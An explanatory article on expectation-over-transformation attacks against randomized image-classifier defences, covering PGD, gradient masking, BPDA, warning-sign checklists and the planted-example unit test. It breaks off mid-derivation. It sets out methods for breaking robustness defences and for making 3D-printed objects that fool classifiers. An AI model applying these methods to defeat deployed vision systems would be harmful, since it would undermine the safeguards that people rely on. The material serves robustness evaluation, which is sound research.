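# Expectation-over-transformation attacks and what they reveal about gradient masking

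## Adversarial examples and how a defence against them is tested

An expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack searches for inputs that fool a machine-learning model whose behaviour is partly random. It does this by averaging over many random draws of that behaviour. When someone proposes a model that relies on randomness to withstand malicious inputs, evaluators use an EOT attack to help test whether the protection is real. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

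### The bound and the search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a small allowed bound so that the model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Take a classifier g that computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, and an image x that it correctly assigns to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if

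$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n.$$

In words, the classifier gets z wrong, z is at most ε from x, and z is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

For images, the distance d is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). A common bound on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image at once by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

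The perturbation is bounded so that the correct answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can identify. The bound is also somewhat artificial. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that real attackers seldom face such a limit, but argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

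To find an adversarial example, the attacker treats the search as an optimization problem. The loss L measures how badly the model does on the correct label; the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

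$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps, y the correct label and θ the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, and that number is the rate at which the loss would rise if the value went up slightly. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then puts any value that has left the allowed range back at the nearest edge. (The method climbs the loss in spite of its name, which comes from treating the task as descent on the negative loss.)

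Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel starts at 100 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The attack often starts from a random point inside the bound instead of the original image, and a careful evaluator runs it from several of these points because the loss has many separate peaks.

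### What the attacker knows

Evaluators usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model, its weights and the whole defence. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A cipher still has a secret key, though, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to have a similar secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

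Random values that the defence draws afresh for every prediction meet both conditions. A single random vector that the defence adds to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. This is why Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attack random defences on the assumption that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn at test time. An attacker who also knew those values would face an ordinary fixed model.

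An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new design for incidental reasons. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents the process of designing adaptive attacks for thirteen defences. The team looked for possible weak points in each paper and its source code, wrote a loss function on which gradient steps had a chance of succeeding, chose a way to optimize it, and repeated the process using what they had learned from the last attempt.

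### Why a low score proves more than a high one

One valid adversarial example proves that the model is not robust at that input for the given ε. It makes no difference how the attacker found the example, because anyone can check it by measuring the distance and running the classifier. A failed attack does not by itself prove robustness, because, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses, a stronger attack might still find an adversarial example within the same bound. A defender therefore has to show that no attack within that bound works.

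An adversarial example is valid only if the change to the image stays within the permitted bound. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to correct the first version of their evaluation because its attack broke this rule. The attack ran in several stages and measured the bound at each stage from the previous stage's output, so the changes added up to ten times the permitted size. The resulting images could not be used to test the defence's claim. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defence.

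Evaluators summarize the result of an attack as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. A correctly run attack finds only real adversarial examples but may miss some, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. Weaker attacks give looser bounds. For example, Mądry and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 model that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The same model's accuracy was 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

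Later attacks lowered such figures further. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a package of four attacks with fixed settings, built around Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, down from the reported 47.04%. They also tested 49 non-random models from published papers and got a lower figure than the original evaluation for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Two years later, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose which attacks to combine. They ran the resulting ensemble on 45 top defences from the public leaderboard RobustBench and improved on the best evaluation then known for 29 of them.

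Attacks should be combined input by input, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a second breaks 20 of those plus 30 others, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Only 20 images survive both, so the reported robust accuracy should be 20%.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, but a proof can sometimes supply a lower bound. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the model that did best against AutoAttack was proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Such guarantees are rare. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that, on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation bounds, provable methods could not yet compete with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples and relies on attacks to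 estimate its robustness. An upper bound alone can be far too high. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the defence that Zhang and colleagues studied kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 10.9% under their adaptive attacks. They used only 100 test images, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of fifty points.

### Randomized defences and how to score them

The defence in that last example is a randomized defence: it draws random values at test time, in the input or inside the model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a much simpler one. It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, resizes it to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, and places the result at a random position on a blank canvas of 331 by 331. The classifier itself needs no retraining. Counting every size and position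 gives

$$\sum_{s=299}^{330} (332-s)^2 = 12{,}528$$

possible arrangements of one picture. The idea is that an attacker tunes the small changes to one arrangement of the pixels, and a shift or a change of scale spoils the tuning.

Xie and colleagues first tried a strong iterative attack on the classifier Inception-v3 without telling the attacker about the random step, and the defended model kept 96.9% accuracy. When the attacker had to fool 21 fixed arrangements at once, accuracy under the same attack fell to 62.9% on a smaller set of 500 images. Another of their attacks, a single gradient step with a larger bound, reduced it to 32.8%. They described an attack on all the arrangements as "computationally impossible", but the drop from 96.9% to 62.9% already suggested that the protection depended on how many arrangements the attacker considered.

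Randomness also complicates scoring, because a randomized model, unlike a fixed one, may classify the same image correctly one time and wrongly the next. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an attacker submits a changed image ten times and the model misclassifies it seven times. Under average accuracy, the image scores 30%, the share of correct answers. Under a stricter rule, the attack succeeds only if the model fails all ten times, so this image counts as robust.

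The difference can be very large over a whole test set. If every image fails in 70% of draws, average accuracy is 30%. The chance that ten independent draws all fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%, so robust accuracy under the strict rule would be about 97% for the same model and the same attack. An image has to fail in roughly 93% of draws to have a 50% chance of failing ten times in a row.

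Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider the opposite rule, in which the attacker may submit the same image N times and wins with a single error. If p is the chance of a correct answer on one draw, the model survives all N attempts with probability

$$p^N.$$

With p = 0.3, an image has a 2.7% chance of surviving three attempts. An image that the model gets right 99% of the time survives a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time. Repeated attempts don't help against a fixed model, because it returns the same answer every time. Counting a single error as a successful attack suits a system such as a spam filter, where an attacker can easily resend a message, but it would be unfair to a system that gives an attacker one try.

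The evaluations described here usually report average accuracy. Xie and colleagues averaged three runs, Croce and Hein five, and Zhang and colleagues ten. The strict rule favours the defence, which makes a successful attack harder to dispute. Athalye and colleagues applied it to random resizing and padding, counting an image as broken only if the model failed all ten times. Their attack, which averages gradients over many random draws, still reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 0.0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported. On another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the rule made a modest difference, with accuracy at 0% under the ordinary count and below 10% under the strict one. A high score under the strict rule alone is weak evidence that a defence works, since the model may be failing most of the time.

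Evaluators can state which scoring rule they used, but a high score is still hard to interpret under any rule. Suppose a PGD attack leaves a randomized defence with 60% average accuracy. There may be few adversarial examples within the bound. Alternatively, PGD may have taken too few steps, or the gradients it followed may not help to find the adversarial examples that exist, which researchers call gradient masking. The gradients of a randomized defence are especially suspect because each one comes from a single random draw, and the next prediction will use a different draw. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model is robust or the search failed.

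## Gradient masking: definition, kinds and tests

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar image in its training set. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that match the same, so the output stays constant and an attacker has no slope to follow. The classifier still has adversarial examples, however. An attacker can build a smooth imitation of it, find adversarial examples for the imitation and try them on the original, where they often work.

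A nonzero gradient can also be useless. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) includes in gradient masking gradients that point the wrong way or are too noisy, and losses whose curvature differs so much between directions that gradient steps work badly.

### Masking, robustness and cost

A very small model shows why the gradient alone cannot settle whether a model is masking. Suppose an image has a single pixel with value x, the loss is

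$$L(x) = \frac{\lfloor 10x \rfloor}{10},$$

and the model makes a mistake once the loss reaches 0.6. The brackets round down to a whole number, so the loss climbs in steps, like a staircase. At x = 0.55 the loss is 0.5 and the slope is zero, and PGD never moves. With ε = 0.1 the attacker may go as far as 0.65, and every value from 0.60 upwards is an adversarial example, so the model is masking. With ε = 0.04 the range ends at 0.59 and the model is robust at this input. The gradient is zero in both cases.

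Some defences make an attack slower without making the model more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because an attacker needs ten seconds instead of one to find adversarial examples against it. Randomness often slows attacks in this way. An attacker who must average 50 gradients where one used to be enough needs about fifty times as much computation per step, but the adversarial examples still exist. The extra computation may matter to a real attacker, but robust accuracy doesn't measure it, by design.

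An attack can also fail because the evaluator stopped it too soon. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence made of several diverse networks, which had kept 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps its accuracy fell to 0%, which shows that its gradients were good enough for the attack to succeed.

A model can mask its gradients and also be truly more robust. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) says that telling the two effects apart is nontrivial. It treats a model that resists white-box attacks well but other attacks only moderately as likely to combine both.

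A model can learn to mask its gradients without anyone designing it to. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found this in adversarial training that uses a single gradient step to make its training examples. Such training rewards the model for a low loss on the images that step produces. The model can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending the loss sharply around each training image so that the single step doesn't reach an image that fools it.

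An Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet took the second route. The single step achieved on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model's gradients were larger than the ordinary model's, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10, so an evaluator who checked only for vanishing gradients would have missed the masking.

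### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it. They distinguish three kinds and give a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. The staircase above has them, and so does any defence that rounds pixel values or compresses the image before classifying it. Numerical problems can also shatter gradients. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network until its final scores are so extreme that the computer cannot calculate a usable gradient from the resulting probabilities. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left such a model with 99% accuracy, while an attack that used the scores directly, before their conversion into probabilities, left it with 1%.

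The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network: a forward pass, which calculates the output, and a backward pass, which multiplies together the slopes of all the components. BPDA runs the real component forwards and puts the slope of a smooth substitute in its place backwards. If a defence applies a function g that changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose slope is 1. For a classifier f and a current image x̂ this gives

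$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

On the staircase, the attacker treats the slope as 1 and raises x in steps of 0.02 from 0.55 to 0.61, where the real loss is 0.6 and the model makes a mistake. The substitute belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack was either ineffective or many times weaker, presumably because it was then targeting a different model. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong.

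Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Let the loss be

$$L(x) = (1 + 5s)\,x,$$

where the defence draws s afresh for every prediction and s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The slope is 6 in half of the draws and −4 in the other half. The expected loss, which is the average over the draws, rises with slope 1, so the attacker should raise x. But PGD uses only the sign of a single slope. It moves up half the time and down half the time, and on average gets nowhere. EOT averages the slopes of many draws before each step. With 100 draws, the average has the right sign about 97% of the time.

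Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from very long computations, such as a defence that cleans the image in many rounds before classifying it. Suppose each round replaces a value u with

$$3u^2 - 2u^3.$$

Any starting value between 0 and 0.5 moves towards 0, and any value between 0.5 and 1 moves towards 1. From x = 0.4, the first three rounds give 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197. After twenty rounds the result is practically 0, and the slope of the whole chain is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store, so the computer records it as zero. At x = 0.5 each round multiplies the slope by 1.5, so it reaches about 3,300 after twenty rounds. An attacker with ε = 0.15 can change the result from 0 to 1 by moving x from 0.4 to 0.55, but the zero gradient at 0.4 doesn't show which direction to move.

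To get round the long computation, Athalye and colleagues change the variable. Instead of searching over images x directly, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning procedure g leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z), \quad\text{so}\quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The attacker then takes the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z, which no longer passes through the twenty rounds. For example, if a cleaning procedure leaves every two-pixel image with equal pixels unchanged, the attacker can use h(z) = (z, z) and search over z. The method needs a continuous range of unchanged images close to the original, which the one-pixel example lacks. A defence that replaces each image with the nearest one a generator network can produce should have such a range, namely the generator's own images. In practice, the defence may not leave those images exactly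 unchanged. This happened with one such defence, and Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead.

EOT addresses only stochastic gradients, the one kind of masking defined by randomness. It does not help with the staircase, where the average of a thousand zero slopes is still zero. Many defences combine several kinds of masking. One that Athalye and colleagues attacked rebuilt images from randomly chosen patches, a process that was both random and non-differentiable, so they needed both EOT and BPDA. An EOT attack on a randomized defence may therefore handle the randomness correctly but still fail because the gradients are useless.

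### The five warning signs

An evaluator who does not know what might be causing gradient masking can look for its symptoms. Athalye and colleagues listed five but warned that the list might not cover every case.

One sign of gradient masking is that a single gradient step does better than an iterative attack. An iterative attack can correct its course after each step, so if it does worse than a single step, it has probably become stuck. Tramèr and colleagues saw something close to this on their masked Inception v3. A small random move followed by one gradient step caused errors on 64.8% of images, whereas an attack with two gradient steps caused errors on 58.3%. On the ordinary Inception v3, the two-step attack did better, by 86.3% to 80.0%. Bad settings can produce the same result without masking. If the bound is 8 on the 0–255 scale, one step of size 8 reaches the edge, but three steps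 of size 1 cover less than half the distance.

Another sign of gradient masking is that an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can. The second, white-box attacker can use every method the first can, so a worse result means that the gradients misdirected the attack. The usual comparison is with a transfer attack, which the attacker computes on one model and applies to another. Papernot and colleagues tested a classifier they had adversarially trained with small perturbations. Adversarial examples computed directly on it succeeded 43.3% of the time, but those computed on an imitation succeeded 71.3% of the time. When they trained the classifier with perturbations twice as large, the direct attack did better, succeeding 29.6% of the time compared with 10.3% for the transfer attack.

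A transfer attack that rarely succeeds is poor evidence against masking, however, because adversarial examples often fail to carry over between models for reasons unrelated to robustness. Query attacks, which use only the model's outputs, avoid this problem but find adversarial examples less efficiently. The leaderboard RobustBench flags an evaluation as doubtful if a query attack beats its gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations, since the query attack may be too weak to beat the gradient attacks.

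The remaining accuracy under an unbounded attack is easier to interpret, at least in principle. With no limit on the perturbation, any attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which leaves nothing to recognise. The model will still give a grey image some label, which will be right for a few of the originals, but an unbounded attacker can also replace the picture with one from another class. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for marks on ballots, one iterative attack left a network with 16% accuracy even though the attack could change every pixel by its full range. The paper concludes that the network masked its gradients against every iterative attack run on it with the usual loss function.

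This sign appears even on well-regarded models. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded versions of Auto-PGD on six published robust models, using ten images for each. The attack failed on two to five images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They concluded that the models' robustness figures were unreliable. That may be too strong, since an attack can fail far from the original image and still search the small permitted region well. The diverse ensemble that fell from 48% to 0% also showed the sign under its original ten-step attack, because the attack used too few steps. Even a success rate of 100% shows only that the attack works at large distances.

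Athalye and colleagues also suggest testing 100,000 or more random points within the bound. If this finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradients were less useful than random guessing. Finding none is much less informative, because random sampling can easily miss adversarial examples that exist. In a linear model with 3,072 equally weighted inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who follows the gradient moves every input in the harmful direction, and the 3,072 effects add up. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about 55 times the effect of one move (the square root of 3,072). Even if a tenth of the full gradient effect were enough to fool the model, a random point would succeed less than once in ten million tries.

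The same test can give false positives on a randomized defence. If a model misclassifies an image in 1% of random draws regardless of the perturbation, 100,000 single predictions will contain about 1,000 errors. The evaluator therefore has to classify each misclassified point repeatedly before counting it as an adversarial example.

The last symptom is a success rate that stays flat as the bound grows. A larger bound includes every adversarial example within a smaller one and should include more, so if the success rate does not rise, the attack is probably failing to find them. The evaluator first has to check that the attack can reach the larger bound. Ten steps of size 1 from the original image never move a pixel by more than 10, so the results for bounds of 16 and 32 will be identical even if the gradients are perfect.

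### Passing the checklist

All five signs concern an attack that is performing badly, and each has an innocent explanation that the evaluator can rule out with better settings. More seriously, researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not mask gradients. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, checks its model for several of the signs and presents the results as showing that the defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

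Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. This defence adds random noise inside the network and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Its creators had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked both with ten steps of PGD at a bound of 4/255. They then repeated the attack on the noisy network, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step.

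| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | PGD | 50.9% |
| With noise | PGD | 60.6% |
| With noise | PGD with EOT, 25 draws | 44.5% |

The noise appeared to add almost ten points of robustness, but under EOT the noisy network did worse than the plain one. The checklist's comparison of single and repeated steps could not reveal this because the result looked normal, with the noisy network keeping 71.2% accuracy under one gradient step and 60.6% under ten. The noise had weakened both attacks, but the ten-step attack was still the stronger one.

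The EOT attack computed 25 times as many gradients as plain PGD, so some of the drop may come from the extra computation rather than the averaging. Masking also explains only the gain from the noise, since adversarial training still gave the model 44.5% robustness. Neither point supports the claim that noise made the network more robust. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist, though they expect some masking to go undetected even then.

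Pintor and colleagues tried to replace the judgement calls with measurements. They defined six indicators, each tied to a particular way in which an attack can fail:

- The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it.
- The loss changes by 10% or more on average between the image and 100 random points extremely close to it, which suggests that single gradients are unreliable.
- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that was not one.
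- The loss was still improving noticeably when the attack stopped.
- A transfer attack fooled the imitation but not the real model.
- An unbounded attack failed.

The third item is an ordinary programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Most of the items have a specific fix, such as EOT for a jumpy loss. For one defence, a classifier with no randomness but a very jagged loss, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, added more steps and fixed the code, and accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. None of the indicators flagged a problem in an adversarially trained model whose original evaluation was sound. But such a result means only that none of the six known failures occurred, and Pintor and colleagues compare it to a program that passes its tests and may still contain bugs.

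### Plots of the loss surface

Another way to investigate is to look at the loss directly. The evaluator chooses an image x and two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and plots the loss at every point

$$x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$$

as α and β vary. One direction normally leads to a known adversarial example and the other is at right angles to it. If the surface slopes smoothly up towards the adversarial example, gradient steps have a good chance of finding it.

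Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of their masked Inception v3 along two directions, the model's own gradient and the gradient of a different Inception network. The loss curved sharply near the image, and the local gradient was a poor guide to the surface further out. A small random step helped the attack so much because it moved the attack out of this distorted region before it computed the gradient.

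With a randomized defence, each point on the plot comes from a separate random draw, so neighbouring points can differ because of the draw rather than their position. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by making three plots of the same defence, a classifier that combines predictions from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. The surface was covered in tall spikes when each point used a fresh draw. Using one fixed draw throughout made it much smoother but still left a significant local minimum. Averaging over many draws showed a stable large-scale shape with small spikes. The comparison suggested that randomness was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

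A plot of the loss shows only two directions out of thousands, for one image at a time. The evaluator must also already know a useful direction, either from another model or from a stronger attack. A jagged plot is good evidence that gradient steps will work poorly, but a smooth plot may leave out the directions in which the loss is jagged.

Pictures of the gradients are an even less reliable test for masking. In many robust models, an attack that pushes an image towards the class "cat" adds shapes that a person would recognise as parts of a cat. The multi-resolution defence also behaved this way, and an unbounded attack on it could draw cat-like images from a blank start. Both results seemed to be evidence against masking, but the defence turned out to have little robustness. Zhang and colleagues recall that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable perturbations with low robustness.

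Robust models often have interpretable gradients, but a model can have them for other reasons, so interpretable gradients do not prove that a model is robust. If following the gradients over a large distance produces a recognisable cat, they carry some information about cats at that scale. They can still mislead an attacker limited to 8/255, who needs to know which small change will alter the label.

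### A test with a planted adversarial example

In all the tests so far, when an attack finds nothing, the evaluator does not know whether there was anything to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* introduces a test that removes this uncertainty by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack can find it. Programmers call a small check of this kind a unit test.

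The procedure works on one image at a time. The evaluator draws some random points well inside the permitted region around the image and others exactly on its edge, and runs them all through every layer of the network except the last. The evaluator then replaces the last layer with a new one trained to sort the points into two classes, "inside" and "edge", and keeps it only if it classifies every sampled point correctly. The original image counts as "inside", so every edge point is an adversarial example within the bound. The evaluator then runs the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified network. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%.

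Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, who devised the test, applied it to published evaluations that had overestimated the robustness of thirteen defences. Eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed, including those of two defences that nobody had yet broken. For one of these two, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images because a programming error let parts of the network change their behaviour during the attack. After correcting the error and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75, the team got a perfect test score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence rejected suspicious images using a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack that took the detector into account reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

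The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. One used a sound attack but ran it against the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. On images that the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

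The evaluator therefore has to adjust the difficulty. Moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the edge points leaves fewer adversarial examples and makes the test harder. For one defence, a strong attack that had reduced the real defence's accuracy to 0.71% kept finding the planted examples as the test got harder, while weaker attacks that had left it at 8.16% and 32.32% began to fail. But even a good attack will fail a test that is too hard. The recommended method is to start with the hardest version and relax it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then compare the attack with random guessing that uses a similar number of tries. The attack's score means little by itself because the evaluator relaxed the test until the attack passed, so the evidence is the gap between its score and that of random guessing.

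Adversarial examples also remain valid when the attack that found them fails the test. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but scored below the pass mark, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of the multi-resolution defence passed the unit test for only 60% of images. Randomness in a defence makes the test harder to set up. The network computes different features for the same point on every draw, so a planted example that fools the new layer once may not fool it the next time. For the guarantee to hold, an evaluator must check each planted point over many draws before running the attack.

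## How an expectation-over-transformation attack is built

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, not to test defences. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when viewed through a camera, because a small change in angle, distance or lighting is enough to undo them.

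A demonstration in ART, a software library of attacks and defences, shows the problem on one picture. Thirty steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255 make the classifier Inception-v3 label a photograph of a tractor as guacamole, with high confidence. When the altered picture is rotated by 22.5 degrees, the classifier labels it "tractor" again, also with high confidence. The demonstration then repeats the attack, averaging over ten random rotations before each step. The classifier labels the new picture as guacamole at all five angles tried, from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees.

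### Objects that fool a classifier from every side

The 2017 attack is targeted, which means that it aims for one chosen wrong label, y*. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a distribution T. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right] < \varepsilon.$$

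The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over random draws. The first expression is the average log-probability of the target label after the transformation. The second limits the average distance between the altered and original inputs as the classifier receives them. For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on the surface and t(x) is a picture of the object from one viewpoint, so a change to a part of the surface that never appears in a picture adds nothing to this distance.

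In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty and maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\rVert_2\right].$$

LAB codes colours so that the numerical distance between them roughly matches the difference a person perceives. A larger λ makes the attack's changes less visible.

The attack also needs a gradient through the renderer, the software that draws the object. For a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each pixel is a weighted sum of the surface colours x plus a constant, so the whole image is Mx + b for some matrix M and vector b. The team modified a standard renderer to supply the information needed to compute M and b, and recomputed both for each new pose.

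"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests of the method on flat images, simulated objects and two objects made with a colour 3D printer. The target classes were chosen at random. The printed turtle's target was "rifle" and the printed baseball's was "espresso".

| Test | Views of each item | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
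| 200 simulated objects | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The classifier gave some other wrong label in the remaining views, often one close to the target, such as "revolver", the turtle's second most common label after "rifle". The attack did not cause every error in simulation, since the classifier was only about 70% accurate on the unaltered images and objects under the same transformations. It recognised the unaltered prints every time. The physical evidence comes from only two objects, photographed by someone walking around them. Some of the alterations in the study were visible, so these results concern a looser kind of adversarial example than one limited to 8/255 per pixel.

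An image that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling generally needs a larger change than one that must survive rotation alone. If the range of transformations is too wide, no solution exists. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases the attacker's change.

### From cameras to randomized defences

Randomly resizing an image as a defence is mathematically the same as moving the camera. The 2017 paper already concluded that such defences were not secure, and Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack several of them in their 2018 work on obfuscated gradients. The main difference is that the defender's code, rather than a photographer, draws the transformation, so a white-box attacker can read the exact distribution from the code. For the turtle, the attacker had to guess a distribution that covered lighting,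 camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

The bound changes too. It now applies to the image that the attacker submits, before the defence transforms it, so the usual projection replaces the colour penalty. Let r stand for all the random values that the defence draws for one prediction, whether they affect the input or the inside of the network. The attack on a randomized defence is then

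$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L(x',r)\right],$$

where L is the loss on the correct label y. The quantity inside the maximum is the expected loss. To climb it, the attacker needs its gradient.

### The gradient of an average

The 2018 paper gets that gradient from an identity. For a classifier f and a random transformation t,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right].$$

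The attacker wants the gradient of the average, on the left side, and can estimate it using the right side by drawing a few transformations, computing an ordinary gradient for each and taking the mean.

The derivation is shortest when there are finitely many transformations. Suppose the defence uses $t_i$ with probability $p_i$. The average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

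$$\nabla_x \sum_i p_i\, f(t_i(x)) = \sum_i p_i\, \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The resizing defence has 12,528 possible arrangements, so an attacker could in principle compute the sum exactly with 12,528 gradients per step. Sampling estimates the sum with far fewer gradients.

Each gradient has to go back through the transformation as well as the classifier. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x f(t(x)) = J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=t(x)},$$

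where the matrix $J_t(x)$ records how each transformed pixel responds to each original pixel. If t moves the picture one pixel to the right, multiplying by the transposed matrix moves the gradient one pixel back to the left. This lines up the gradients from different draws before the attacker averages them. Without it, the average would mix together values that belong to different parts of the picture.

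The identity needs three conditions. First, f and t must be differentiable at the points where the attacker evaluates them. Most networks have kinks where the slope changes abruptly, but these seldom matter because a random draw almost never lands exactly on one.

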